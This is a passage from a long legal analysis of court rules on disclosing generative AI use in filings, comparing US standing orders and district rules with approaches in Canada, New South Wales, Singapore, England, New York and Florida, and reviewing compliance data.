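The main argument for telling clients is that they cannot consent to a risk they do not know about. The information belongs to the client, who also bears the consequences if it leaks or if a chatbot's forecast leads to a bad settlement. A client who knows about the AI use can refuse it, ask for a safer tool, or negotiate the fee.

Opponents reply that clients pay for a sound contract or a won case, and that lawyers have never had to report which database or template they used. Legal Tech Monitor's *Should Using AI Mean Lower Fees* (2025) adds that duties to tell clients about technology appear while it is new and are "ultimately abandoned" once everyone uses it. The history of email partly supports this. In the 1990s some state bars wanted lawyers to get clients' consent before emailing confidential information, and in 1999 the ABA decided that ordinary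 email was generally acceptable. But in 2017 the ABA called for stronger protection of some sensitive messages, so the concern about leaks remained after lawyers no longer routinely had to ask for consent. California's proposed comment includes both a technology's novelty and its risks as factors in deciding what to tell clients.

The reply is convincing for a tool that changes neither the risk to the client nor the price, such as a secure program that tidies a lawyer's prose. It is weak on confidentiality, because a good result does not restore a lost privilege. It also fits poorly with hourly billing, since clients have agreed to pay for the time the work takes, not the result.

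## Which courts require disclosure, and in what form?

Most courts do not require lawyers to disclose whether they used AI. The courts that do require it differ on which tools count, where the notice must appear and how much it must reveal. In the United States, the rules can vary between judges in the same court, and a lawyer may have to tell the judge about using a chatbot even when they don't have to tell the client.

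### How many American courts have such a rule?

In August 2023, only four judges had standing orders limiting AI in court filings, according to Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023). By June 2026, the law firm's public tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, had 688 entries about AI used in drafting or filings. Of these, 145 were labeled "Requires Disclosure and/or Verification", 357 were labeled as suggesting cautious use of AI, and five prohibited AI.

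Even 145 is an inexact count of disclosure rules. The "and/or" in the label also covers orders that only tell people to check their work. The tracker also mixes rules with court decisions, so Nebraska has two entries under the label, one for its district-wide rule and one for a case in which a judge applied it. The count leaves out a Western District of North Carolina order that makes filers sign a certificate about AI, because Ropes & Gray list it as a prohibition. That order is a single entry, although seven judges issued it.

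National Law Review's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) reports that "hundreds" of state and federal judges have issued or amended orders, rules and guidance on AI, but many of these documents don't ask for disclosure. One example is a May 2025 general order by Randy Crane, a chief judge in Texas, which warns that AI can produce false information and reminds people that they are responsible for whatever they sign (Martinson, 2025, *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*).

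### The first order did not require disclosure

Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas wrote the first standing order on generative AI in May 2023. Lawyers in his cases had to file a certificate, and he would strike the filings of anyone who didn't. In the certificate, the lawyer promises either that no part of any filing "will be drafted by generative artificial intelligence" or that a human being will check any AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2023).

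This requirement is an AI certification in the terms used here, though some lists of court orders class it as a disclosure rule. Because of the "or" in its wording, a lawyer who drafts everything with a chatbot signs the same sentence as a lawyer who never uses one, so the signature doesn't show whether the lawyer used AI. The sentence also covers filings the lawyer has yet to write, which makes it a promise about future conduct.

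Other judges soon required more. Stephen Vaden, then a judge at the US Court of International Trade, ordered lawyers to name the program they used, identify every passage drafted with its help, and certify that using it had not exposed confidential or proprietary business information to any unauthorised party. The order gave some protection to people whose information a lawyer might paste into a chatbot. Most court rules on AI leave that protection to the lawyer's professional duties.

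### Three judges in Philadelphia

The federal trial court in Philadelphia has at least three versions of the disclosure duty. Judge Michael Baylson issued his a week after Starr's order. His *Standing Order Re* (Baylson, 2023) requires anyone who used AI "in any way" to prepare a filing to say so plainly, and to certify that they have checked the accuracy of every legal and factual citation. The order isn't limited to generative AI, so its wording covers a spell-checker that uses machine learning.

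Judge Kai Scott's March 2025 order, *Standing Order Re* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania), is much narrower. It applies only when someone has used generative AI "in a citation of any legal authority". That person must name the program and certify every legal citation. The order does not require a lawyer to disclose that a chatbot wrote ten pages of factual background with no legal citations.

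Magistrate Judge José Arteaga added a policy in May 2025 that, according to Martinson's summary, requires lawyers and self-represented litigants to identify the portions that AI generated, disclose the tools, and certify that they have checked all citations. It also warns that anyone who fails to comply may face a fine, referral to the state bar or any other sanction the judge considers appropriate.

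Identifying the portions AI wrote is the hardest requirement to meet honestly. A lawyer may paste in a chatbot's paragraph, then rewrite, move and cut parts of it until nobody can say which words came from the chatbot. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang in California has a more workable order. According to Yeary's April 2026 survey of such orders for the Drug and Device Law blog, it requires lawyers to label any filing whose text AI helped write and to keep records of the relevant passages in case the court asks.

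A lawyer in Philadelphia could face more than one of these orders in a single case. *Judge Arteaga's Practices and Procedures* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2024) lists Baylson among the judges the court assigned Arteaga to. If Baylson referred part of a case to Arteaga, the lawyer might have to disclose any use of AI to one judge and mark individual passages for the other.

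### District-wide rules

A few federal districts have adopted one rule for all or most of their judges. This removes differences between judges in the same district, but the districts' rules are worded very differently. The table includes Starr's certificate for comparison.

| Rule | What the filer must provide | Does the judge learn that AI was used? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr, May 2023 | One certificate for the case: no AI drafting, or a person will check it | No |
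| Hawaii, November 2023 | A declaration titled "Reliance on Unverified Source" | Only if a source is missing from the standard legal databases |
| Western District of North Carolina, June 2024 | A certificate with each filing: no AI research outside four named databases, and a lawyer or paralegal checked every statement and citation | No |
| Northern District of Texas, September 2024 | A notice on the first page of the brief | Yes, but not which tool |
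| Nebraska, December 2024 | A certificate with each brief: no generative AI, or a human signatory verified everything it generated | Usually |

Of the five rules, the one that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas adopted after public comment comes closest to requiring disclosure alone. It covers briefs in civil and criminal cases. A party that used generative AI to prepare a brief must disclose this under the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence", but need not name the tool or state that anyone checked the output. The judge can order the party to identify which parts AI prepared. As *Wilson v. KIPP Texas* showed, a party that leaves the notice off certifies that no generative AI was used.

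Individual judges can still add to a district-wide rule. Yeary quotes a certification requirement by Matthew Kacsmaryk, another judge in the same district, who writes that AI platforms have many uses in law but that "legal briefing is not one of them." Anyone who disagrees may ask him for permission to use AI for briefing and explain why.

North Carolina's certificate is stricter about checking than about disclosure. In *Smith v. Polk Co.*, decided in August 2026, a lawyer had failed to file the certificate, and her papers contained invented quotations. She told the court that she checked citations with LexisNexis software and that the AI program in her practice, which she did not name, "cannot hallucinate". The court replied that its order requires a lawyer, or a paralegal working at a lawyer's direction, to do the checking (Berman, 2026, *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed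 Insufficient*). The court only warned her because she had accepted responsibility.

Judges there have been more forgiving when the missing certificate did no harm. In *Mayar v. Department of State* (2025), plaintiffs without a lawyer used AI to translate parts of a motion into English and did not attach the certificate. The government asked the court to strike the motion. Judge Kenneth Bell refused, writing that the certification existed to protect the court from fictitious citations and that opponents should not use it "as a sword" against people unfamiliar with the local rules and the language. His reasoning seems right, but it means that filers cannot predict from the text of the requirement alone how a judge will treat an omission.

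Nebraska's certificate let filers choose between two statements. The second begins "to the extent such a program was used", which suggests AI use but does not state it. In *Goins v. Father Flanagan's Boys' Home* (2025), a self-represented plaintiff cited invented cases and included no certificate. Judge John Gerrard warned him but declined to strike his brief, because it contained no "substantive misrepresentations of law", according to Ropes & Gray.

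The Nebraska court has since proposed dropping its disclosure requirement. Amendments it published for comment in September 2025 would keep the certificate only for word limits (U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska, *Summary of 2025 Proposed Amendments to Local Rules for Public Comment*, 2025). People who use generative AI would still have to verify their filings and could be penalized for failing to, but they would no longer sign anything about it. The parallel rule for criminal cases would lose its certificate too.

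Hawaii's order is unusual because it also covers some material written by people. According to Cades Schutte (2024), "unverified sources" include AI platforms and people paid to write material that isn't tailored to the case. A filer who relies on such a source must declare it and verify that the material is not fictitious. No declaration is necessary if all the sources can be found on standard research tools such as Westlaw. A lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot therefore has to look up every case to know whether a declaration is due, and one who does so will rarely have anything to declare.

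### One brief, three answers

Suppose a lawyer finds cases with Westlaw's built-in AI research tool, uses ChatGPT to turn notes into one paragraph about the facts, and corrects the commas with a grammar checker. The lawyer reads every case and checks every sentence. The table applies the rules of three jurisdictions to this example: two American districts and Canada's Federal Court, which hears matters such as immigration and patent cases.

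| Tool | Northern District of Texas | Western District of North Carolina | Federal Court of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tool in Westlaw | Probably disclose | Allowed, nothing to disclose | Nothing to declare, unless its text goes into the brief |
| Chatbot that wrote one paragraph | Disclose | Nothing to disclose, provided it did no research | Declare |
| Grammar checker | Unclear | Nothing to disclose | Nothing to declare |

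The Texas rule defines generative AI as a tool "capable of" producing new content in response to a prompt after learning from a large collection of examples. Westlaw's research tool fits this definition because it writes answers to questions, and the rule has no exemption for legal databases. It is still unclear whether a brief is "prepared using" a tool that only helped find cases. A simple grammar checker falls outside the definition. But many grammar checkers now include a chatbot that can rewrite whole paragraphs, and on a literal reading the definition covers these even if the lawyer used them only to correct commas.

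In Texas, the doubts hardly matter for this brief, because the chatbot's paragraph already requires a notice on the first page and one notice covers all the AI use in the brief. If the lawyer deletes that paragraph, they have to decide whether searching Westlaw with AI still requires the notice. A Canadian lawyer who deleted it would clearly have nothing to declare.

North Carolina's certificate forbids AI research except with the tools built into Westlaw, Lexis, FastCase and Bloomberg. If the lawyer had used a start-up's research product, the certificate would be false even if the cases were accurate. The paragraph ChatGPT wrote is allowed because it was based on the lawyer's own notes. If ChatGPT had also suggested a legal argument, the lawyer would have to decide whether that counted as research. Either way, a lawyer who signs truthfully does not mention ChatGPT to the judge.

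The three Philadelphia judges would require different disclosures for the same brief. Baylson's order covers all three tools. Scott's covers only the Westlaw tool, and only if it helped with the citations. Arteaga's policy requires the lawyer to identify the paragraph the chatbot generated.

A rule that covers any use of AI can also produce misleading disclosures. A standing order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia (2025) requires disclosure of AI used "in any capacity", in prescribed wording. Someone who used only an AI grammar checker would have to sign a statement that the document "was generated with the assistance of" the tool, and certify under penalty of perjury that they had reviewed the document independently. A judge could easily read this as an admission that AI wrote the brief. The experiments on disclosure suggest that readers mark work down most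 when they believe a machine did all of it.

### Canada, New South Wales and Singapore

Canada's rule gives clearer answers because it depends on what AI contributed to the document instead of what the tool can do. The Federal Court's first notice, in December 2023, required parties to disclose in the opening paragraph of a document if AI had created or generated any of its content. The May 2024 revision, summarised in Smart & Biggar's *Updated Federal Court Notice On The Use Of AI-Generated Content* (2024), requires a declaration if AI "directly provided" content, but not if AI only suggested changes to, or criticised, something a person had already written. The court's rule of thumb is whether AI's role "resembles that of a co-author".

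The notice doesn't settle whether a declaration is required in some cases, such as when a lawyer asks a chatbot for an outline and then writes every sentence personally. The outline came before any human draft, so it wasn't a critique of one, but none of the chatbot's words reached the court. A human colleague who supplied the whole structure of an argument might well expect credit as a co-author.

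The court also promised that a declaration will not "in and of itself" lead it to draw an adverse inference about the document. This means only that a judge will not discount an argument merely because AI helped to write it. Judges may still look harder at the citations in a declared document, and probably will, since the purpose of the rule is to alert them to AI content. Under the revised notice, lawyers who take over a case should also use their best efforts to declare AI content in earlier filings if they have reason to believe it is there.

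The New South Wales practice note sets different rules for different documents. Affidavits and witness statements must include the declaration of non-use described earlier. An expert needs the court's permission before using generative AI to draft a report. Lawyers may use AI for written submissions, the equivalent of an American brief, but must then state in the submissions that they have verified that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant. This duty applies only to people who used AI, so the statement also signals its use. The note does not cover tools that only correct spelling or grammar.

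This division makes more sense than one rule for everything, because a judge can test a legal argument by reading the cases but can't test a witness's wording that way.

Singapore's courts require people to disclose their use of generative AI only if the court asks. Under a guide in force since October 2024, people may use it to prepare court documents, but not to create evidence, and they remain responsible for the contents. Answering the court's question falsely would be a breach. The American Bar Association treats clients' questions about AI in much the same way. Singapore's rule spares careful users a notice they may fear, but a judge is unlikely to ask unless something already looks wrong, so the court will seldom learn of AI use that left no visible errors.

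### Can a court compel the disclosure?

In the Colorado challenge mentioned earlier, *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, Judge Nina Wang ruled on her own standing order in April 2026. The plaintiff relied on due process and equal protection as well as free speech and work product, and accused the court of "legislating from the bench".

The fullest constitutional defence of AI disclosure rules in court is *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The post points out that courts already require many statements in briefs, such as word counts, proof that the other side received a copy, and the names of those who funded an outside group's brief. These requirements generally don't face First Amendment scrutiny. The post allows that a rule forcing lawyers to express a viewpoint, for example by including the Pledge of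 Allegiance, might be unconstitutional.

This is a convincing answer on free speech, but it helps less on work product, because a word count reveals nothing about how a lawyer prepared the case. Complying with Wang's order also reveals very little about that. An order to hand over the prompts would be a much harder case, since a prompt may contain the lawyer's theory of the dispute and its weak points. *Hessert* does not decide whether a court may order that. A court with the power to require disclosure does not have to use it, and several courts, including the Illinois Supreme Court, have chosen not to.

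### What do judges have to disclose?

The rules above apply to people who file documents and do not require judges to say whether AI helped with a ruling, although many judges use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, which 112 answered. Of those, just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Westlaw's AI research features were the most common choice.

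Few judges reported using AI for the rulings themselves. Of the 110 judges who answered a question about what they used AI for, 30% used it for legal research. Two judges said they used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and two to make decisions. The response rate was 22%, so these figures are rough, and judges who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to reply.

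The answers also show that a simple question about AI use can be unreliable. Fifteen judges who had reported using particular AI tools, three of them weekly, later ticked "I don't use AI in my work". The researchers think this may be an oversight or may reflect only occasional use. One judge asked whether text prediction counted. Lawyers face the same uncertainty when they must answer a standing order about AI used "in any way", but they can be punished for a wrong answer.

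A third of the judges permitted their staff to use AI, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. Several said they did not know whether their staff used it. One judge described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write a memo she had already written herself, and ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake.

Errors of this kind became public in July 2025, when two federal judges withdrew rulings. In a securities case, Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion that contained invented quotations and misdescribed decisions. In a case about a state law on diversity programmes, Henry Wingate of Mississippi had issued an order that named people who were not parties. Neither judge told the parties at the time that AI was responsible. Both explained the errors in letters published that October by Senator Charles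 Grassley, who had questioned them. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone, against chambers policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with drafting.

The intern's conduct was hidden use in the ordinary sense, by a junior employee breaking a rule. The judges' silence is harder to classify because no rule required them to explain. In interim guidance issued on July 31, 2025, the federal courts' administrative office asks judges and staff to consider whether they should disclose AI use, but leaves the decision to them. There is some reason to treat judges differently from lawyers, because judges publish reasons that the losing side can examine and appeal. But an invented quotation can do more harm in a court order than in a brief, because the order can bind people until somebody notices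 the error. The New South Wales Supreme Court tells its judges not to use generative AI at all to formulate their reasons for judgment, so the question of disclosure should not arise for its most important documents.

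## Why have other courts rejected disclosure rules?

Courts that reject disclosure rules mostly reason that whoever signs a document is already responsible for its contents, whether or not a chatbot helped write it. In 2026, New York and Florida based statewide rules on this reasoning, requiring accurate citations but not disclosure of AI use. An official working group in England took a similar view of lawyers' arguments but wants stricter rules for testimony.

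### The first refusals

The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, came close to adopting a rule on AI use. The draft would have required anyone filing a brief to certify either that they had not used generative AI in drafting it or that a human had checked all the AI-generated text.

The court asked for public comments. *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* (Paykin, 2026), written for the New York State Bar Association, describes some of them. Two lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright called the rule "unnecessary", and another commenter thought court rules about AI might be "a passing fad". On June 12, 2024, the court dropped the proposal but warned lawyers that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense."

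The Fifth Circuit's decision to abandon its draft rule applied only to briefs filed in that court. Less than three months later, the Northern District of Texas, whose cases go to the Fifth Circuit on appeal, adopted its rule requiring a notice of AI use on the first page. Nebraska's federal trial court adopted wording similar to the abandoned draft that December, and has since proposed dropping it.

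Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Chicago, adopted a disclosure requirement in June 2023 and later withdrew it. His order, quoted in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, required anyone who used generative AI for research or drafting to name the tool and explain how they had used it. He also wrote that he would treat a signature as a promise that the filers, "as living, breathing, thinking human beings", had read every authority they cited. Rule 11 still applied to every filing after the withdrawal, so lawyers had to do as much checking as before.

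The Illinois Supreme Court adopted a policy, effective January 2025, that allows AI use that meets legal and ethical standards. Under the policy, state courts should not require disclosure of AI use in pleadings, the documents that set out each side's claims.

Paykin writes that most federal judges who issued AI orders have since narrowed them, withdrawn them or let them lapse, but gives no source. Ropes & Gray's tracker still had 145 entries for disclosure or verification in June 2026, so courts don't seem to be abandoning these rules in general.

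### New York and Florida in 2026

The New York Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that people who file papers "should not be required" to tell the court they used AI, because their duties are the same for every document. New York's policy, Part 161 of its court administrators' rules, took effect on June 1, 2026.

Individual judges may adopt their own rules on AI, and Part 161 only encourages them to use its model rule. Part 161 does not expressly prohibit judges from requiring disclosure, though doing so would go against its stated policy. Under the model rule, anyone who signs a paper prepared with AI certifies that they reviewed it carefully and that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material.

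Part 161 defines AI so broadly that a spell-checker might qualify. A disclosure rule with that definition would produce many pointless notices, but Part 161 only requires lawyers who use AI to check the document, which they already had to do.

New York's legislature could still override the policy. Assembly Bill 8546, which was pending when Paykin wrote in July 2026, would require filers to attach a separate affidavit to anything drafted with generative AI. The affidavit would disclose the use of AI and certify that a person had verified the content.

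Florida has gone further than New York by forbidding its lower courts to require disclosure. Several of the state's judicial circuits had introduced their own disclosure rules in the preceding months. Starting in April, the Fifteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *In re: Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) required filers in Palm Beach County to name any AI program they had used and certify that they had independently checked every fact and citation. Filers who did not disclose their use of AI risked a fine, a referral to the state bar or having the document struck out.

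The Supreme Court of Florida replaced these orders on May 28, effective June 15, with *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), order AOSC26-12. The court called the earlier orders "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns" but objected that they had created a "patchwork" of different obligations. It ruled that "courts may not impose such requirements", whether through local orders, judges' own procedures or "other means". Courts may still teach people about AI and warn them about sanctions. It is less clear whether a judge who suspects that a chatbot wrote a particular brief may ask, since a single question is not a standing requirement but the phrase "other means" is broad.

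The court replaced the local orders with an amendment to Rule 2.515, which lists what people promise when they sign a filing. Lawyers and self-represented litigants now also promise that the legal authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited". The change loosened the rules in some ways and tightened them in others, as some invented filings in Palm Beach County illustrate.

| Filing | Under the April order | Under the statewide rule |
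|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes the whole brief, the lawyer checks everything, and the brief doesn't mention AI | Breach | No breach |
| A lawyer who used no AI gives the wrong volume number for a real case | No breach | Breach, on the wording |
| A chatbot invents a quotation from a real case | Breach | Unclear: "accurately cited" may or may not cover quotations |
| A chatbot invents a fact, but every citation is correct | Breach | No breach of the new promise, but perhaps of the older promise that the document has good grounds |

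A signer can also break the new promise by an honest mistake. Florida's older promise about good grounds is made only to the best of the signer's "knowledge, information, and belief", much like the promises in Rule 11. The promise about citations has no such limit, so a signer who is fooled despite a reasonable check has still made a false statement. Judges can allow for good faith, because the rule lets them decide whether to impose a sanction and which one.

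### England and Wales

A Civil Justice Council working group considered whether England and Wales needed new court rules on the use of AI. Its interim report of February 2026, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, proposed that pleadings and skeleton arguments (the English equivalent of briefs) need no declaration about AI, provided they name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. The group worried that declarations would raise further questions for judges to resolve and add to delays.

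After the consultation, the group reported in July that existing professional duties were "sufficient" for this kind of drafting (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*). Its final report, which appeared at the end of October, kept to that position. The group rejected a general duty for lawyers to declare AI use or identify their tools (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*) and decided against making parties ask permission to use AI (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*).

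The committee that writes the civil procedure rules would have to adopt these recommendations, starting with a practice direction that brings together the existing duties and explains the penalties for misusing AI.

Some English lawyers wanted more openness. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, told New Law Journal that training and good governance of AI "must work alongside new rules on transparency".

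### Does a disclosure add anything to a signature?

Paykin argues that disclosure rules duplicate existing law. Today, a lawyer who filed a brief like the one in *Mata* in a New York state court could face sanctions for frivolous conduct, professional discipline and, in some cases, an order to pay the other side's fees. A law that bars lawyers from deceiving the court, which Paykin traces to 1275, allows triple damages and criminal prosecution. In January 2026, a New York appeals court used existing rules to penalise a lawyer and a litigant for 23 fabricated cases.

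One argument for disclosure is that a general signature doesn't remind lawyers to check anything specific. They sign everything they file, often in a hurry. A question about AI could prompt them to read the cases they cite while there is still time. Florida's highest court partly accepted this argument. It added a specific promise about citations because of "the demonstrated risks of generative AI", which suggests it didn't think the old promises were enough.

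But a reminder about citations can serve this purpose without mentioning AI, and it reaches more of the people who need it. A lawyer who doesn't know that a clerk used a chatbot can honestly file a brief without an AI notice, but would still have to look up the cases before honestly promising that they exist. It takes evidence on error rates to tell whether either reminder changes what lawyers do.

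Disclosure rules also give courts a false statement to punish when a lawyer lies about using AI. In *Mata*, Judge Castel had to infer the lawyers' bad faith from weeks of evasions. If they had signed a statement that no AI was used, he could have compared it with Schwartz's later admission. Such a statement helps once a lawyer has admitted using AI or a judge has found a citation that only a chatbot could plausibly have invented. By then, though, there is usually invented material to punish as well, as there was in *Wilson v. KIPP Texas*.

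A badly drafted rule loses even this advantage. Under the New York bill, a lawyer who swears a false affidavit about AI risks prosecution for perjury. Paykin points out that a lawyer who files no affidavit doesn't face that risk, and the bill sets no other penalty. Such a rule mainly creates risks for people who try to comply. The Northern District of Texas avoids the problem by treating a failure to disclose AI use as a certification that no one used it.

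### Can a court say what counts as using AI?

Carolyn Elefant, a lawyer who commented on the Fifth Circuit's draft rule, asked when exactly a lawyer "uses" generative AI. The rule didn't make clear whether this includes a lawyer who reads a computer's suggested sentence and rejects it, or one who puts the sentence into a draft and then rewrites all but a few words.

The Palm Beach order tried to clarify which tools filers had to disclose by listing products. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's drafting assistant required disclosure, but Westlaw Precision and grammar checks did not. For anything else, filers were to "exercise caution and discretion when distinguishing the type of AI used". That is hard advice to follow when the penalty may be contempt of court. Paykin thinks the New York bill would cover Westlaw Precision, along with translation software, text recognition for scanned documents and the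 calendar on a lawyer's phone. The English working group expected it to get harder to tell which tools count, because AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software.

Clearer drafting can keep a disclosure rule from covering every use of AI. Canada's Federal Court requires disclosure only when AI directly provided content, which excludes grammar checks and most research. But AI use is so widespread that even with a better definition, most briefs would carry a notice, and a judge would learn very little from it.

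Disclosure becomes less useful for deciding which briefs to check as more lawyers use AI. Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs, ten of which contain citations fabricated by chatbots, and everyone discloses AI use honestly. If lawyers used AI for 100 of the briefs, a clerk who checks only those finds all ten and skips 900. If they used it for 900, the clerk can skip only 100. In practice, disclosure may be even less useful, because people careful enough to read the court's rules on AI are probably also more likely to check their citations.

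Disclosure of AI use can still help with mistakes that a citation check doesn't find. The English interim report warns that AI tools can reproduce biases and errors from their training data, and that these may be harder to spot than invented cases. For instance, a chatbot might summarise a real case in a slanted way, and a judge who knew that a chatbot had written the summary might read the case more closely. The accuracy promises in New York and Florida don't directly address this problem, though a judge who reads the important cases anyway would notice the slant without being told about the AI.

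### Deterring useful tools

Grossman and colleagues argued in 2023 that disclosure orders would discourage lawyers from using tools that could lower their clients' costs. The experiments on the disclosure penalty make this plausible, but none of the main ones tested judges, and no one seems to have measured how many lawyers gave up a useful tool because of an order.

Supporters of disclosure might answer that the rules are meant to deter some AI use, since a lawyer who won't put "I used ChatGPT for this" on a brief may not have checked it well enough to file. That is a fair argument about careless users, but a lawyer who checked every word must file the same notice. The Canadian court's promise not to hold a declaration against anyone lowers the risk to careful users, at least with the judge. Without such a promise, a disclosure rule may lead some of them to hide their AI use instead of giving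 it up.

### People without lawyers

A common objection to AI rules is that they burden self-represented litigants, and it is partly right. These litigants are less likely to know about a judge's standing order, and they usually can't afford the databases lawyers use to check cases. English judges accept in their guidance that a chatbot may be the only source of advice some of these litigants have.

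Some of the strongest critics of disclosure rules for lawyers would accept them for self-represented litigants. Grossman and colleagues "see no problem" with requiring these litigants to disclose help from AI, and compare it to rules in some places that make a litigant, or the lawyer who secretly drafted a filing for them, tell the court about the help. The English working group thought such a declaration would at least warn the judge that the material might be false, but noted that litigants might ignore the requirement. It left the question open in February and, in its final report, asked the Council to urgently consider guidance for these litigants.

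The difference makes sense because the argument that disclosure rules duplicate existing duties is weaker when a litigant has no lawyer. Self-represented litigants must not knowingly mislead the court, but they have no professional training and answer to no professional regulator. Paykin notes that they account for most of the AI-tainted filings in US courts, according to Charlotin's database.

A simple disclosure rule is also easier to follow than Florida's rule. A person can comply with a disclosure rule by writing "I used ChatGPT" at the top of a motion. Florida's rule requires the same person to find and check every case, and they may face dismissal if one doesn't exist. For self-represented litigants, a plain question about AI use on the filing form, with a warning that chatbots invent cases and no penalty for answering yes, seems better than not mentioning AI or requiring only a strict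 promise. Florida's trial courts can now give that warning, but they aren't allowed to ask filers whether they used AI.

### Why evidence is different

A judge can check a chatbot's legal argument by reading the cases. A witness statement, however, is useful only because it reports what a particular person saw, heard or remembers, which the judge cannot look up.

*R v Gibson*, a criminal appeal decided in England in September 2026, is an extreme example. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes how a police officer uploaded a victim's interview to Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and asked it for a victim personal statement (VPS) that would secure the highest sentence. The officer wanted "the most tear‑jerking VPS to make a judge or reader weep". The appeal judges called this "deplorable" and said nobody should ever rely on a statement prepared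 that way in a criminal case.

They also found that the statement had not increased the sentence. The sentencing judge seems to have recognised it as rhetoric and relied only on facts from the victim's own interview, such as the attacker's balaclava and her fear that he would kill her. But this is weak evidence that courts don't need a declaration, because the officer had asked for something extravagant. A judge would have had little to notice if the request had been to make a witness sound slightly more certain about the time of an accident.

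For trial witness statements, the English working group first proposed that the lawyer should declare that AI had not generated the content, including by rephrasing or strengthening the evidence. The July update reported divided views, with some doubt about whether cross-examination and the existing statement of truth might be enough. In the final version, witnesses themselves would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). The group said it cared about the result of using AI, not the tool. A witness could therefore sign truthfully after using a spell-checker, but not after letting a chatbot change "I was worried" to "I was terrified".

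The word "influenced" is vague, a problem that also counted against disclosure rules for briefs. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports concern that even routine preparation and research might count. For example, a lawyer might ask a chatbot to read a company's emails and suggest ten questions for a witness, who then answers in their own words. The chatbot would have written none of the answers, but its questions would have affected what the statement covered. Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"* reports that the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers opposed even the narrower declaration during the consultation, warning of side disputes that would add cost and delay.

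Those burdens are easier to justify for testimony than for legal argument, because a court has fewer other ways to discover that software changed a witness's account. The rule committee could reduce them by giving examples of what "influenced" means.

Expert witnesses fall in between, because they may properly use AI to analyse data or search long documents. The interim report cites a survey of 525 experts, 20% of whom had used AI in that role. The working group therefore wants experts to disclose any AI use that generated or influenced the substance of a report, in enough detail for the other side to test it. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a British judge told expert witnesses in November to be open about their use of AI.

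New York excludes evidence from Part 161, stating that separate considerations apply to it. This makes affidavits awkward to classify, because the policy counts them as "papers" but they are often also offered as evidence. Florida's order makes no exception for testimony, so, read literally, it prevents a trial court there from adopting the kind of witness declaration that the English group recommends.

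## Do lawyers comply, and do the rules reduce false citations?

Very few lawyers seem to obey the disclosure rule of Canada's Federal Court, which is the best documented. Whether such rules reduce fabricated citations is unknown, because nobody seems to have compared similar filings made under a disclosure rule and without one.

### Three or four declarations

The Federal Court has required parties to declare AI-generated content since December 2023. Paul Crampton, then its chief justice, said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 included a declaration, according to CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. That is one filing in every 7,000 to 9,300. By "filings" he probably meant new cases, since more than 24,000 of them concerned immigration and a colleague spoke of 24,000 "cases" that year. One case can include several documents that each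 need a declaration, so the rate per document may be lower.

The number of declarations has barely changed since. In November 2024, Justice Alan Diner, who chairs the court's technology committee, said it had received two, one in English and one in French (Schmitz, 2024, *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*). By May 2025 the total was "only 4–5 at last check", according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025), and the court expected about 35,000 new cases that year. Crampton gave no new number in October 2025, but he found it "disconcerting" how few lawyers were declaring AI use (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*).

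Far more lawyers than this use AI. Crampton said that when conference speakers ask who uses it, more than half the room raise their hands. Canadian Lawyer's *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* describes a poll of 409 graduates of Canadian law schools, taken between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 54% used AI regularly or as an essential part of their daily work, and 16% did not use it at all. In the United States, State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that use rose from 30% to 62% in two years, and Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports 83% in a survey of more than 700 lawyers.

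The surveys count lawyers who use AI for anything, while the Federal Court's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) requires a declaration only for court documents with content that AI generated. A lawyer who uses AI every day to dictate letters and criticise drafts never has to file one. The difference between these percentages and the declarations is therefore not a measure of hidden use.

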